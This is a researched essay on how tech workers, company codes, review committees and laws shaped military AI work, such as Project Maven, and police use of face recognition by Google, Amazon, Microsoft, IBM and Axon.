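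The handover in 2019 showed more clearly how Google interpreted its principles. Kent Walker, a senior vice president, told staff in an email obtained by The Intercept that another technology company would take over the Maven work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers. Google's internal ethics review had approved the new vendor. Google would thus stop building Maven's image recognition but could still rent out computers for the project. One factor in the principles was whether Google was supplying a general-purpose tool or a custom solution, and server rental is a general-purpose service.

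The weapons pledge lasted six years and eight months. Google removed it in February 2025, and in 2026 agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, according to Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026). Google still conducted ethics reviews, and in February 2026 it left a $100 million Pentagon contest for drone-swarm technology after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

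### The JEDI bid

In October 2018 Google announced that it would not bid for JEDI. In a statement quoted by Android Central's *Google withdraws its bid for Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract*, the company said that it could not be sure the work would fit its AI Principles and that parts of the contract required government certifications it didn't have. It added that it would have bid for portions of the work if the Pentagon had allowed several vendors. Fortune (2018) treated the single-vendor rule as one of the main causes of the withdrawal.

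These reasons are hard to separate. A company that can choose its portion of a contract can avoid the parts that violate its principles, so the objection to a single vendor may have been partly ethical. The Group of Nine's refusal may also partly explain the missing certifications, since an air gap was one of the measures Google lacked. But Amazon was the favourite to win and Google was well behind, so citing its principles allowed Google to leave a contest it would probably have lost.

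Later events suggest that the practical obstacles mattered more, and that the ethical doubts were either minor or limited to particular parts of the work. Microsoft won JEDI in 2019, although people identifying themselves as its employees had published an open letter asking it not to bid. The Pentagon cancelled the contract in 2021 after a long legal dispute with Amazon, and replaced it with one for several vendors. In December 2022 Google won a place on the new contract alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Its weapons pledge was still in force, but the work was no longer reserved for a single vendor and Google had gained more certifications.

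### Maven without Google

More than a dozen large defence firms offered to take over Google's work on Maven, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Google's own algorithms also stayed in use despite the protest. They supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019, Kraus writes, and afterwards the Maven team kept using them while another company maintained them. The team stopped using them in early 2020, when Apple bought that company and ended its Maven work.

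Palantir, a data analytics company, gained the most. It began building a prototype for Maven in 2018, while Google was still under contract. The prototype became the Maven Smart System, which combines video, satellite images, text and other data on one screen and helps officers find and choose targets. Palantir's business with the Pentagon had been shrinking, and one member of the Maven team told Manson that the project "brought Palantir back to life". Amazon and Microsoft also supply Maven.

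The programme grew quickly once the United States began helping Ukraine in 2022. On its busiest day, one US Army corps passed 267 possible targets to Ukrainian forces with Maven's help. Every branch of the US military now uses the Maven Smart System, and NATO acquired its own version in 2025. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over much of Maven, told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from under a hundred to a thousand, and that large language models had then raised it to five thousand. These figures describe capacity, and the official's agency had an interest in Maven's success, but the growth far exceeds anything Google's employees were discussing in 2018.

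The largest reported use of Maven so far began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, and 13,000 within a month. A strike on the first day hit a girls' school in the city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Press reports citing US officials confirmed American involvement and blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its own findings by late November. Palantir has said there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, September 2026). Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed and that their users may have been unable to keep up.

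In *Maven's dawn*, written for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that Maven's early use in Somalia had reduced civilian harm, although supporters have long argued that better image analysis would spare civilians. Civilian harm increased after Maven arrived there in December 2017, but which strikes used the software is classified, so the increase can't be attributed to it. The United States had also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017 and was carrying out more strikes.

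The protest did very little to stop Maven, because other companies built it and made it much larger than the system Google had left. They may have taken longer than Google would have, but nobody has produced a good estimate of any delay. Many of the employees also had the narrower aim of not working on targeting themselves, and most of them achieved it for several years.

The protest may have affected the Pentagon's policies more than its software. Losing Google alarmed officials, and an internal memo that June warned that the department had to win the "hearts and minds" of AI experts. The department then asked the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, to draft ethical principles for military AI. The department adopted a version of them in 2020, but they did not prevent Maven from expanding rapidly. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the dispute also interrupted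 an internal discussion about telling weapons engineers more clearly that Pentagon policy did not ban autonomous weapons, though the interruption was described at the time as temporary.

### The case against withdrawing

Many people at the Pentagon thought Google had made the wrong moral choice. Chris Lynch, who ran the Defense Digital Service, a Pentagon technology team, told the Center for Public Integrity that the military would use AI whether or not Google helped. He said that if the best engineers declined, the military would have to pay less capable people to build a worse product, which could endanger soldiers and lead to mistakes. General Joe Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, objected that technology companies were willing to share intellectual property in China, and in effect with the Chinese military, while refusing to work for the American military. Google was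 then experimenting with a censored search engine for China, so the charge of inconsistency had some force, but it was not a reason to help with Maven.

Lynch's argument is serious, but it conflicts with the common claim that protests are futile because somebody else will do the work. If Google's replacements were as good and as fast, its withdrawal did not harm the military. If they were worse or slower, the protest did change something, and whether that change was good depends on how a better Maven would have been used. A more accurate system might kill fewer bystanders in each strike, but it might also make strikes so easy that commanders order many more, which could raise total civilian deaths.

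In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after the military mistook an aid worker for an Islamic State bomber. Maven was not involved in the strike. According to Kraus, a member of the Maven team wrote on LinkedIn that the ten would have been alive if AI had been put on drone feeds without delay, and blamed Google's resistance.

This accusation could be true, but the public evidence for it is weak. An Air Force investigation found that the video had shown a child at the site about two minutes before the launch. The people watching missed the child, and software that detects people might not have. But the more basic error was misjudging who the man was and what he had been loading into his car, which turned out to be water containers. A system that labels people and vehicles would not have corrected that error. The accusation also depends on Google's departure having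 caused a delay of more than two years, but the Maven team kept using Google's algorithms after the company left.

### Protests that failed

Staff pressure is usually less powerful than accounts of Google's protest can suggest. In February 2019, dozens of Microsoft employees published a letter asking the company to cancel a $479 million contract to adapt its HoloLens headsets for the US Army. The headsets add digital images to what the wearer sees, and the employees argued that they would distance soldiers from the reality of killing. Microsoft had already told employees with ethical objections that they could ask to move to other work. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, rejected the request within days, saying the company would not withhold technology from the institutions of elected governments.

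The contract grew in 2021, when the Army agreed to a production deal worth up to nearly $22 billion. But soldiers who tested the headsets reported headaches and nausea, and the programme fell behind. In 2025 Anduril, a defence company, took it over from Microsoft. The technical problems explain Microsoft's exit far better than pressure from its employees does.

Clarifai, a New York image-recognition start-up, also worked on Maven. In early 2019 some of its employees asked the chief executive, Matt Zeiler, to promise that its technology would not go into autonomous weapons. Zeiler refused, and told staff that it would probably contribute to such weapons one day. Liz O'Sullivan, who had helped lead the objections, resigned, and Clarifai continued its military work. A defence contract matters more to a small company than Maven did to Google, whose revenue came overwhelmingly from advertising.

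Joseph Redmon quit computer vision research as an individual. He had created YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a fast and widely used program for detecting objects in images, and had released the code for anyone to use. In February 2020 he announced on Twitter that he had quit because of the field's military uses and its effects on privacy. Two months later Alexey Bochkovskiy and two colleagues published YOLOv4, and the company Ultralytics released YOLOv5 soon afterwards. Few engineers are harder to replace than Redmon was when he invented YOLO, but once the code and papers were public, other people could improve it without him.

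Later protests at Google have also had little success. The Nation (2025) describes Project Nimbus as a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing and AI to Israel, including its military. After employees held sit-ins against the contract in April 2024, Google fired 28 people, according to Weiss (2024), and kept the contract.

Maven differed from these cases in several ways that probably helped the protesters. The contract was small compared with Google's other business, and Google had usually stayed out of military work. The company had also hidden the contract from most of its staff and misled them about how much it was worth, so even employees who didn't object to working with the military had a reason to be angry. Tyler Breisacher, a software developer who resigned in April 2018, complained to Bloomberg about both the poor communication and how Google's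 software was being used.

### How often protests succeed

Nobody seems to have a reliable success rate for protests of this kind. In Collective Action in Tech, an archive of protests by technology workers, the entry for the Group of Nine records the date, number of workers, company and issue, but has no field for the outcome. Its description mentions that Hölzle postponed the air gap but leaves out what later happened to the feature.

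In *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, the broadest academic count, Abdalla (2025) used US newspapers to find 153 actions by workers at Google and Microsoft up to March 2025. Anonymous leaks and passive internal protests, such as petitions, each made up 22%, and lawsuits 16%. Only 22 actions concerned war or Palestine, about half as many as concerned pay, benefits and employment status. Reported actions peaked in the late 2010s.

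Abdalla concludes that successes have become rarer, partly because companies retaliate more and sign contracts that don't allow them to cancel under pressure from workers. This fits the Nimbus case. Because the press favours successful protests, the true success rate is probably lower than one calculated from newspaper reports. Success is also hard to define. Google's employees got the company to leave Maven but didn't stop the project, so a researcher could reasonably classify their protest as a success or a failure.

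Six of the efforts described here were collective attempts to stop military work: the Maven petition, the Group of Nine, Microsoft's two open letters, Clarifai and Nimbus. Only the first two achieved anything, and both took place at Google in the first half of 2018. Six well-known cases can't establish a success rate, but they suggest that circumstances at Google that year were unusual.

Those circumstances have changed. In an interview in the Nolan article, the author's namesake Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, said that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened employees' bargaining power. She said technology workers had never organised well because companies had usually treated them generously. The Maven protest had spread on a mailing list, and she said Google learned from it to control internal communication, shutting down its internal social network and many of the mailing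 lists.

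## Facial recognition for the police, 2018 to the present

Three weeks after Google told its cloud staff that it would leave Project Maven, Amazon employees were circulating a letter asking the company to stop selling face recognition to the police. Amazon kept selling it to them for another two years. Then, within four days in June 2020, IBM left the general face recognition business, and Amazon and Microsoft said they would withhold the technology from US police. However, two of the three companies had no known US police customers for face recognition.

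Face recognition software converts a picture of a face into a string of numbers and compares them with the numbers for faces in a database. If the similarity score for two faces is above a chosen threshold, the software reports a match. A lower threshold finds more of the people being sought but also produces more false matches. Police mostly use the software to identify an unknown suspect by searching mugshots or driving licence photos. Errors matter even more when cameras scan crowds. If the software wrongly flags one passer-by in a thousand, a camera that scans 10,000 people a day will flag about ten innocent people and may not flag anyone the police are looking for.

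### The evidence of bias

In February 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed in *Gender Shades* that commercial face analysis software worked much worse for some groups than for others. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and used them to test how well products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ classified people as male or female. For women with darker skin, the error rates were 20.8% for Microsoft, 34.5% for Face++ and 34.7% for IBM, compared with 50% for random guessing. No product misclassified more than 0.8% of the men with lighter skin. The portraits were mostly posed and clear, so the researchers expected higher error rates on ordinary photographs.

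Buolamwini and Gebru tested software that classifies faces by gender, which police don't need, and left the testing of identification to later work. The US standards agency NIST tested identification software from almost 100 companies in December 2019. According to VentureBeat, NIST found that the systems misidentified Asian and African faces 10 to 100 times more often than white faces.

Buolamwini's work did change products. When she and Deborah Raji retested the three companies' software for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 1.5% and IBM's to about 17%. Amazon's error rate, which they measured for the first time, was 31%. An Amazon vice-president attacked the research in a blog post, and nearly 80 AI researchers defended it. The changes improved accuracy, but more accurate software is also easier to sell to the police.

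The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested identification directly in July 2018, using Rekognition, the service Amazon was marketing to police. Snow (2018) reports in *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* that the ACLU compared photos of every member of Congress with 25,000 arrest photos. The software wrongly matched 28 members, and the test cost $12.33. Nearly 40% of the false matches were people of colour, who made up about 20% of Congress. Roughly one in ten members of colour were wrongly matched, compared with one in 25 white members, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. The racial mix of the arrest photos may explain some of the gap.

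The ACLU had used Amazon's default threshold of 80% similarity. Amazon replied that police should set it to 99%, and said it had found no false matches in its own test at that level against a much larger collection of faces. This is a fair objection to the figure of 28. But Amazon did not require police to use the higher setting. Its best-known police customer, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, told Gizmodo in 2019 that it did not use a threshold.

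### Letters and refusals, 2018 and 2019

The Amazon letter of June 2018 was part of a larger campaign. In May the ACLU had published documents showing that Amazon was selling Rekognition to police. On 18 June the ACLU set out to deliver over 150,000 petition signatures to the company, along with a letter from nearly 70 organisations and one from investors, according to its *Letter from Shareholders to Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos regarding Rekognition* (2018). Employees' objections became public a few days later. *Amazon Employees Want Jeff Bezos to Stop Selling Rekognition to Law Enforcement* (Gray, 2018) reports that the employees also wanted Amazon to stop providing cloud services to Palantir, which supplied software to the immigration authorities.

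The letter did not include the number of signers. An anonymous employee later put the number at 450, far below the 4,000 who had signed Google's Maven petition, although Amazon was the larger company. Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business, said it would sell face recognition to any government as long as the sale was legal. In May 2019 a shareholder proposal to halt sales to governments won only 2.4% of the vote.

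Engadget's *Google pledges to hold off on selling facial recognition technology* (2018) reports that on 13 December Google said it would not offer cloud customers a "general-purpose" face recognition service until it had worked through important policy questions. Such a service would have let any developer, including a police contractor, add face recognition to a product. Google said it wanted the technology to be consistent with its "principles and values", and it had published its AI Principles six months earlier, so this is a plausible case of a company code holding a product back.

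But Google had been wary of face recognition before it had a code. In 2011 Eric Schmidt, then its executive chairman, said Google had built the technology for identifying people and decided to stop, which he knew of it doing with no other technology. The code may have turned this reluctance into a public commitment. By making that commitment, Google gave up some possible sales but lost no existing customers.

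In April 2019, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had recently refused to sell its existing face recognition software to a California law enforcement agency for use in officers' cars and body cameras. The agency wanted to scan the face of everyone its officers pulled over, according to Claims Journal (2019). Microsoft concluded that officers would hold innocent women and members of minorities for questioning disproportionately often, because the software's training pictures were mostly of white men.

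That reasoning closely follows *Gender Shades*, which Gebru co-wrote while working at Microsoft Research. Microsoft also had an internal process for reviewing sensitive sales by then. Smith did not name the agency, and no one outside the company has confirmed his account, which weakens the case. Weiss (2019) reports that Microsoft also turned down a camera system for the capital of a country that the non-profit Freedom House rated as not free, but sold face recognition to an American prison.

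### Four days in June 2020

On 25 May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, a Black man, by kneeling on his neck, and protests spread across the United States. Democrats in Congress responded with a police reform bill. One provision would have banned face recognition on footage from body cameras and police cars, according to the Wilson Center's *Why Banning Facial Recognition is Not Enough*.

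IBM acted first. On 8 June its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to the bill's sponsors that IBM no longer offered general-purpose face recognition or analysis software. He opposed using anyone's technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling, and called for a national debate about whether police should use face recognition at all. The letter, reproduced in *IBM takes a stand on race and bias*, also encouraged police to use body cameras and "modern data analytics techniques", which IBM could still sell.

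IBM's letter to Congress changed the political debate more than it changed what police could buy, since IBM gave up very little. The company had removed face recognition from its public programming service in September 2019, nine months before the letter, according to Computer Weekly's *Technology firms come under scrutiny for ties to law enforcement*. VentureBeat reported that IBM had no publicly known face recognition contracts in the United States. Stephanie Hare, an independent researcher, told a conference that companies drop unprofitable technologies all the time but don't usually write to Congress about it.

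Amazon's announcement on 10 June was more significant, because Amazon was actively selling to police. It banned them from using Rekognition's face recognition for one year, to give Congress time to pass rules. *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year* (Pisani, 2020) reports that the company did not say why it acted then or answer questions about whether the ban covered federal agencies. Amazon also did not publish a list of its police customers, so the value of the business it gave up is unknown.

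Microsoft followed on 11 June, when Smith said the company would not sell face recognition to US police departments until the country had a national law "grounded in human rights". *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police* (Vanian, 2020) reports that he also said Microsoft was not selling it to them at the time. The pledge made an existing practice public and harder to reverse, but no police department lost a product. The ACLU complained that Microsoft was meanwhile lobbying for state laws that would legitimize police use.

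Smith said that if every responsible company left the market to suppliers unwilling to take a stand, that would not necessarily serve Black Americans well. He was arguing for a law. The ACLU also wanted a law, but a much stricter one.

### Why the companies acted then

The timing suggests that the protests over Floyd's murder prompted Amazon's decision. Amazon had resisted its employees, civil rights groups and some of its investors for two years. Its shareholders voted on Rekognition again on 27 May 2020, and two weeks later the company stopped selling it to police. During those two weeks, huge crowds were protesting against the police and Congress had a bill before it, while the research and the employees' demands stayed the same. Amazon mentioned Congress in its statement.

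The companies singled out face recognition because researchers had published its racial error rates and the ACLU had spent two years publicising them. The protests don't explain that choice, since demonstrators were mainly angry about police violence and the same companies sold police plenty of other technology. Microsoft had built a network of cameras and licence plate readers with the New York police, and Amazon's doorbell company, Ring, had agreements with more than 400 police departments (CBS News, *Microsoft workers call on the company to drop its police contracts*). Neither company ended those arrangements that week. Without the research and the ACLU's campaign, the companies might have responded to Floyd's murder with only donations and statements.

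Staff pressure probably mattered less. On 8 June more than 250 Microsoft employees emailed the chief executive, Satya Nadella, asking him to cancel contracts with the Seattle police and other forces. The pledge came three days later, but the demands that CBS News lists concern police contracts in general and don't mention face recognition, which Microsoft wasn't selling to police. The company kept its other police business despite the employees' request.

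The pattern was similar at Google. On 22 June, Bergen (2020) reported in *Google workers ask CEO to end company's work with police* that more than 1,600 employees wanted the company to stop selling technology to law enforcement. Google had already declined to sell a general face recognition service, but it did not agree to end its sales to law enforcement. Workers at both companies seem to have had the most success where their employer had the least to lose.

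Amazon's employees have a better claim to some of the credit, since they had asked for almost exactly what the company eventually did. Their letter made selling Rekognition more embarrassing, and in June 2020 executives may have worried about new staff protests. But two years had passed since the letter, and none of the three announcements credited employees. Nobody has published the internal emails or minutes that would show how much the employees influenced the decision.

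Investors probably had the least influence, since most shareholders had voted with management. The civil rights groups and the researchers made face recognition the obvious thing to drop, and the protests then made dropping it urgent. Some of those researchers were computer scientists acting on ethical concerns, so engineers' ethics played a part. They measured the products and published the results, which they could do without the companies' consent.

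### The ACM's statement

The ACM entered the debate after the companies had acted. On 30 June 2020, its US Technology Policy Committee called for "an immediate suspension" of private and government uses of face recognition that were known, or could reasonably be expected, to harm people's established rights (ACM, 2020). The committee's chair, James Hendler, said the technology had many harmless uses but was not yet "reliably unbiased enough" to use when people's liberty was at stake.

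The statement came 22 days after IBM's letter and 19 days after Microsoft's pledge, so it can't have caused either. Committee members might have told the companies something similar in private, but there is no public evidence that they did. The companies could easily have influenced the statement instead, since a professional society can more easily call for a suspension once three of the largest companies in its field have announced one. The statement may have helped later, for instance when Amazon was deciding whether to extend its pause, but nobody has shown that it did.

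The ACM probably influenced face recognition more through its conferences than through the statement or the ACM Code. Raji and Buolamwini presented their retest of the companies' products at a 2019 conference that the ACM co-sponsored. The ACM gave their results an audience and the credibility of peer review, and the companies had to respond.

### Axon and its ethics board

Axon makes Tasers and is the dominant supplier of police body cameras in the United States. If it added face recognition to its cameras, thousands of officers could scan the people they met every day. In 2018 Axon appointed an outside ethics board to advise on its AI products. The board is a useful test of a review committee whose members' careers don't depend on the company.

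The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) describes a board of eleven members, including AI researchers, lawyers and former police chiefs. Axon offered each member $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each of two annual meetings, though some declined the fee. Members could question the company's engineers about unreleased products, but they could not approve or block anything. In return for this access, they signed agreements to keep the products confidential. Several civil rights advocates had declined to join, partly because of these agreements.

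In June 2019 the board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. The board said the technology should at least become far more accurate, and equally accurate across races and genders, before Axon considered deploying it. Even then, the board said, no community should adopt it without an open democratic process. The board asked Axon to commit to not developing face matching products.

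Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, said the company would follow the recommendation and would not sell face matching on its body cameras "at this time", Complex reported. Smith cited the board's advice when he announced the decision, which is better evidence of influence than exists for most of the other companies. But he also mentioned technical limitations, which would have made the product easier to postpone. Axon continued to research the technology in its laboratory.

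The relationship broke down in 2022 over a different product. Axon wanted to put Tasers on drones, and the board voted 8 to 4 against even a limited trial with police. After a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, the company still announced a plan to station the drones in schools. Barry Friedman, the board's chair, and seven other members resigned in protest, according to Ada Derana's *AI-powered police body cameras get tested in Canada* (2025), which carries an Associated Press report. Smith paused the project within days, apparently because of the threat of a public row.

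The resignations also had a downside, because Axon lost the people who had recommended against face recognition and would have known most about any plan to bring it back. On 3 December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that could recognise faces. The cameras compared people with two watch lists, one of 6,341 people whom police had flagged as dangerous or likely to escape, and another of 724 people with serious warrants. About 50 officers took part. They did not see the results on patrol, and staff analysed the matches later at the station.

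Smith called the trial early research, not a product launch. He said the technology had become much more accurate since 2019, which could be true. The board had never said its objection was permanent, but it had set conditions, and Axon has not shown that it met them. The company acknowledged that distance, lighting and camera angle could still reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin, and it would not say whose software it was using. Friedman, now an outsider, asked Axon to publish its evaluations and objected that the trial had gone ahead without proper public debate.

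The board's advice kept face matching off Axon's cameras for about six and a half years, even though it had no legal force. It is hard to say how much of the delay Axon would have chosen anyway, since the software was poor in 2019 and the events of 2020 made any launch in the United States unattractive. Motorola Solutions, Axon's main competitor, said it could also add face recognition to body cameras but had chosen not to use it to identify people proactively, so competitors did not undermine Axon's decision during those years by selling the feature instead.

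Police had planned to end the trial at the end of December, but Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026) still described it as under way in April 2026. In October 2026 Axon announced a new camera, the Body 5, with 25 times the AI processing power of earlier generations, which it said would support current and future AI features (Axon, 2026). The extra power would presumably make it easier to run face recognition on the camera, if Axon decides to sell that feature.

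### What became of the promises

Amazon extended its one-year pause indefinitely on 18 May 2021, according to the ACLU of Washington (2021), and appears not to have lifted it since. The pause covers only police comparing faces in criminal investigations. In January 2024 a Justice Department inventory disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition to find weapons, nudity and other content in images, which Amazon said was consistent with the pause. In December 2025 Amazon also introduced face recognition for Ring doorbells. The customers are householders, but police can ask them to share their footage.

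Microsoft wrote its pledge into the terms for its cloud services, which prohibit US police departments from using its face recognition. In 2024 it added a similar rule for the OpenAI models it sells through its cloud. The pledge was to last until Congress passed a national law, which it has not done. The police reform bill of 2020 passed the House of Representatives but not the Senate, so Microsoft has not had to decide whether a law was good enough.

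IBM's exit looks the least complete. In 2023 The Verge and Liberty Investigates reported that IBM had signed a £54.7 million contract with the British government for a biometrics platform that would offer face matching to police and immigration officials. IBM said that this was not general-purpose face recognition and was not for mass surveillance. Krishna's letter had covered only general-purpose software, but few people who read the headlines in 2020 would have expected such a contract. Google had promised the least and seems to have changed the least. Its cloud image service still detects faces but does not identify people.

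US police could still buy facial recognition from other companies. In 2020 the Japanese company NEC, which also supplies London's Metropolitan Police, and the American start-up Clearview AI said they would continue to serve law enforcement. Clearview's product is more intrusive than Rekognition was, because it searches billions of photos the company has copied from websites. In September 2025 the US immigration agency ICE agreed to pay Clearview several million dollars. A federal inventory published in January 2026 listed NEC as the supplier of Mobile Fortify, an app immigration agents use to scan people's faces in the street.

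The largest companies' absence may still have slowed the spread of face recognition, because they might have built cheaper products and sold them more widely. Rekognition was cheap enough for the ACLU to run its test for the price of a pizza, and police departments that already used Amazon's cloud could have added it easily. But any department that wanted face recognition and had the budget could find another supplier.

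Facebook shut down its face recognition system and later returned to the technology, though its case did not involve sales to police. On 2 November 2021 its parent company, Meta, said it would close the system that recognised users in photos and delete the face data of more than a billion people. Meta cited public concern and uncertainty about regulation. It had also just paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit in Illinois, where companies need people's consent to collect face data, so the law deserves at least as much credit for the shutdown as ethics.

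Meta did not promise to give up the technology for good. In October 2024 it began testing face recognition to detect scam advertisements that misuse celebrities' pictures and to help users recover locked accounts, both much narrower uses than the old system's. But in February 2026 The New York Times reported that Meta was planning a feature, called Name Tag internally, that would let people wearing its smart glasses identify others. An internal document suggested launching it when critics would be busy with other concerns. The feature would bring back much of what the company gave up in 2021, and strangers would find it harder to avoid.

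### Pauses compared with laws

San Francisco banned its police and other city departments from using face recognition in May 2019, more than a year before the companies' announcements, and Boston followed in June 2020. By early 2022, well over 80 million Americans lived in places that had banned or heavily restricted the technology, according to an ACM announcement reproduced on drwebdomain.blog, *A New ACM TechBrief Spotlights Privacy, Ethics Problems with Facial Recognition Technology* (2022). The European Union now bans police from scanning faces live in public, with exceptions for serious crimes such as kidnapping and terrorism.

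A large advantage of a ban over a company's pause is that it applies to the buyer. Amazon's pause only stops San Francisco's police from using Amazon's software, while the city's ban also covers Clearview and products that don't exist yet, so a new supplier can't undo the decision.

Laws don't always last longer than voluntary commitments. California's ban on face recognition in police body cameras took effect in January 2020 and expired three years later, so Axon's voluntary commitment outlasted it by almost three years. Virginia and New Orleans both loosened their restrictions in 2022. Oregon's ban on analysing body camera footage with face recognition dates from 2015 and had no expiry date. A legislature has to debate a repeal in public, whereas a company can change its policy in a blog post, but a law with an expiry date can lapse without that debate.

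Police also find ways around bans, so such rules need someone with the power and the will to enforce them. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run face searches for them. Edmonton police began the Axon trial without the approval of Alberta's privacy commissioner. The commissioner said the law required approval, and the police disagreed. Pixel Envy's *Edmonton Police Preempt Privacy Commissioner in Facial Recognition Bodycam Deployment* quotes CBC News on the dispute.

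Illinois's biometric privacy law lets people sue companies that collect their face data without consent. Facebook settled a lawsuit under the law for $650 million. The ACLU also used the law to sue Clearview, which had shown no sign of yielding to criticism. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop selling access to its face database to most private companies across the United States, and to stop serving police in Illinois for five years.

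## Company review committees and the chatbots Google held back

Google's 2018 decision not to sell a general-purpose face recognition service began as a proposal from reviewers in its cloud division, and a council of senior executives approved it, according to Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021). Unlike Axon's ethics board, which could only advise, a review committee with authority can block a product, so such committees are the most direct way for a company code to affect what gets built. But their members usually work for the company, and the people with the final say often run the business too. Google's chatbots are the best-documented test of what happens when a company's code conflicts with its business interests.

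### How a review works

Google's *The AI Principles Review Process* describes four steps. Any team can ask for a review, and reviewers also look through new research papers and product ideas. They work out which of Google's AI Principles apply, estimate the likely benefits and harms, and consult colleagues who specialise in subjects such as privacy and security. They then recommend tests or changes. Finally, they decide whether the project should go ahead, and their decision can become a precedent for later reviews.

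A review can end in approval, approval with conditions, or refusal, according to Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation*. Common conditions include testing for unfair bias and publishing a description of the model and its data. Projects that could affect several parts of the company go to the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of senior research, product and business executives who make the final decision.

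Google's cloud division had two committees of its own. One reviewed products, and the other reviewed custom AI work for customers. The second committee had four members, all senior executives, and a project could go ahead only if all four agreed. They could also refer difficult cases to a higher level.

Most of Google was less strict. In 2023 two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews were almost entirely voluntary outside the cloud business and research papers, though they were required for research in sensitive areas such as biometrics or children. A team that had missed a problem, or wanted to hide one, could therefore launch a product without a review.

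Microsoft gives its teams less choice. According to Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a filing with the OECD, teams must notify the company's Office of Responsible AI of any "sensitive use". Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) gives three criteria, and meeting any one of them is enough:

- The system could have a serious effect on someone's legal status or opportunities in life, for example by deciding who gets healthcare first.
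- It could cause significant physical or psychological injury.
- It could restrict human rights, as cameras in public spaces might if they discourage people from protesting.

Specialists then advise the team on risks and safeguards. A Responsible AI Council of corporate vice-presidents sits above them and is led by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. The council holds quarterly oversight meetings, so it can discuss only a small fraction of the cases.

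Both processes give a worried engineer someone to approach besides their own manager, which the ACM cannot offer, but neither gives outsiders a vote. Google announced an outside advisory council in March 2019 but dissolved it nine days later, after employees objected to one of its members. OpenAI appointed its own outside council in 2025.

### Products the committees refused or restricted

In September 2020 a financial company asked Google's cloud division to help it decide whom to lend money to. Google expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year, and wanted a foothold. A committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers discussed the request and voted unanimously against it in October, according to a Reuters investigation in Euronews' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021). (Google's own account gives the deal committee only four members,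 so the others may have been advisers.)

The committee worried that the software would learn from past lending decisions and repeat their discrimination. If a bank used to reject reliable borrowers from one neighbourhood, its records don't show that they would have repaid their loans. Software that learns from those records may go on rejecting people like them. The committee therefore paused all custom work on creditworthiness until Google could deal with the problem.

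This is one of the better cases for a company code. Google dates the concern to 2017. The cloud product committee decided against a creditworthiness product in 2019 and again in mid-2020, citing the principle about unfair bias, and the deal committee turned down many of the custom proposals it saw that year. Several groups reached the same decision repeatedly, so it is unlikely to be an excuse invented afterwards. But the account comes from Google, and American law already prohibited discrimination in lending, so lawyers may have had the same objection. Google also gave up only a possible future business. Lenders could go elsewhere, for instance to Upstart, which assesses borrowers with machine learning and went public two months after the committee's vote.

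Google's handling of emotion recognition shows that it is easier to block a new product than to withdraw an old one. In 2020 its senior council held back new services for reading emotions, partly because people in different cultures express feelings differently. In 2021 a cloud committee began reviewing a 2015 service that labelled faces as showing joy, sorrow, anger or surprise. Google appears to have kept that service, since its documentation still described the four labels in 2025.

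In June 2022 Microsoft announced that its face analysis software would no longer guess people's emotions, or attributes such as age and gender. New customers lost access to these features at once, and existing ones had a year to stop using them. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, cited privacy, scientists' disagreement about what emotions are, and the risk that inferences from faces might not hold across regions and groups of people. Microsoft announced the change together with a new version of its Responsible AI Standard, the internal rules that put its AI principles into practice, so the link to a company code is fairly direct.

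However, a company has a commercial reason as well as an ethical one to drop emotion-detection software if it is unreliable. Microsoft made an exception for an app that describes the world to blind people. Amazon kept selling emotion labels as part of Rekognition, so customers had an obvious substitute. Since February 2025 the European Union has banned most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, whichever company supplies it.

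Microsoft delayed and restricted its software for imitating voices. The software could copy a person's voice from a short recording, which might help people with impaired speech but could also produce fake recordings of politicians. The Sensitive Uses panel debated it for more than two years and consulted Smith. Microsoft released it fully in February 2021, on the conditions that the company verified the speaker's consent and that specially trained staff approved each purchase. These conditions probably prevented some misuse by Microsoft's customers, but they did not apply to other companies' tools. In January 2023, people used a new tool from the start-up ElevenLabs to fake celebrities' voices within days of its release.

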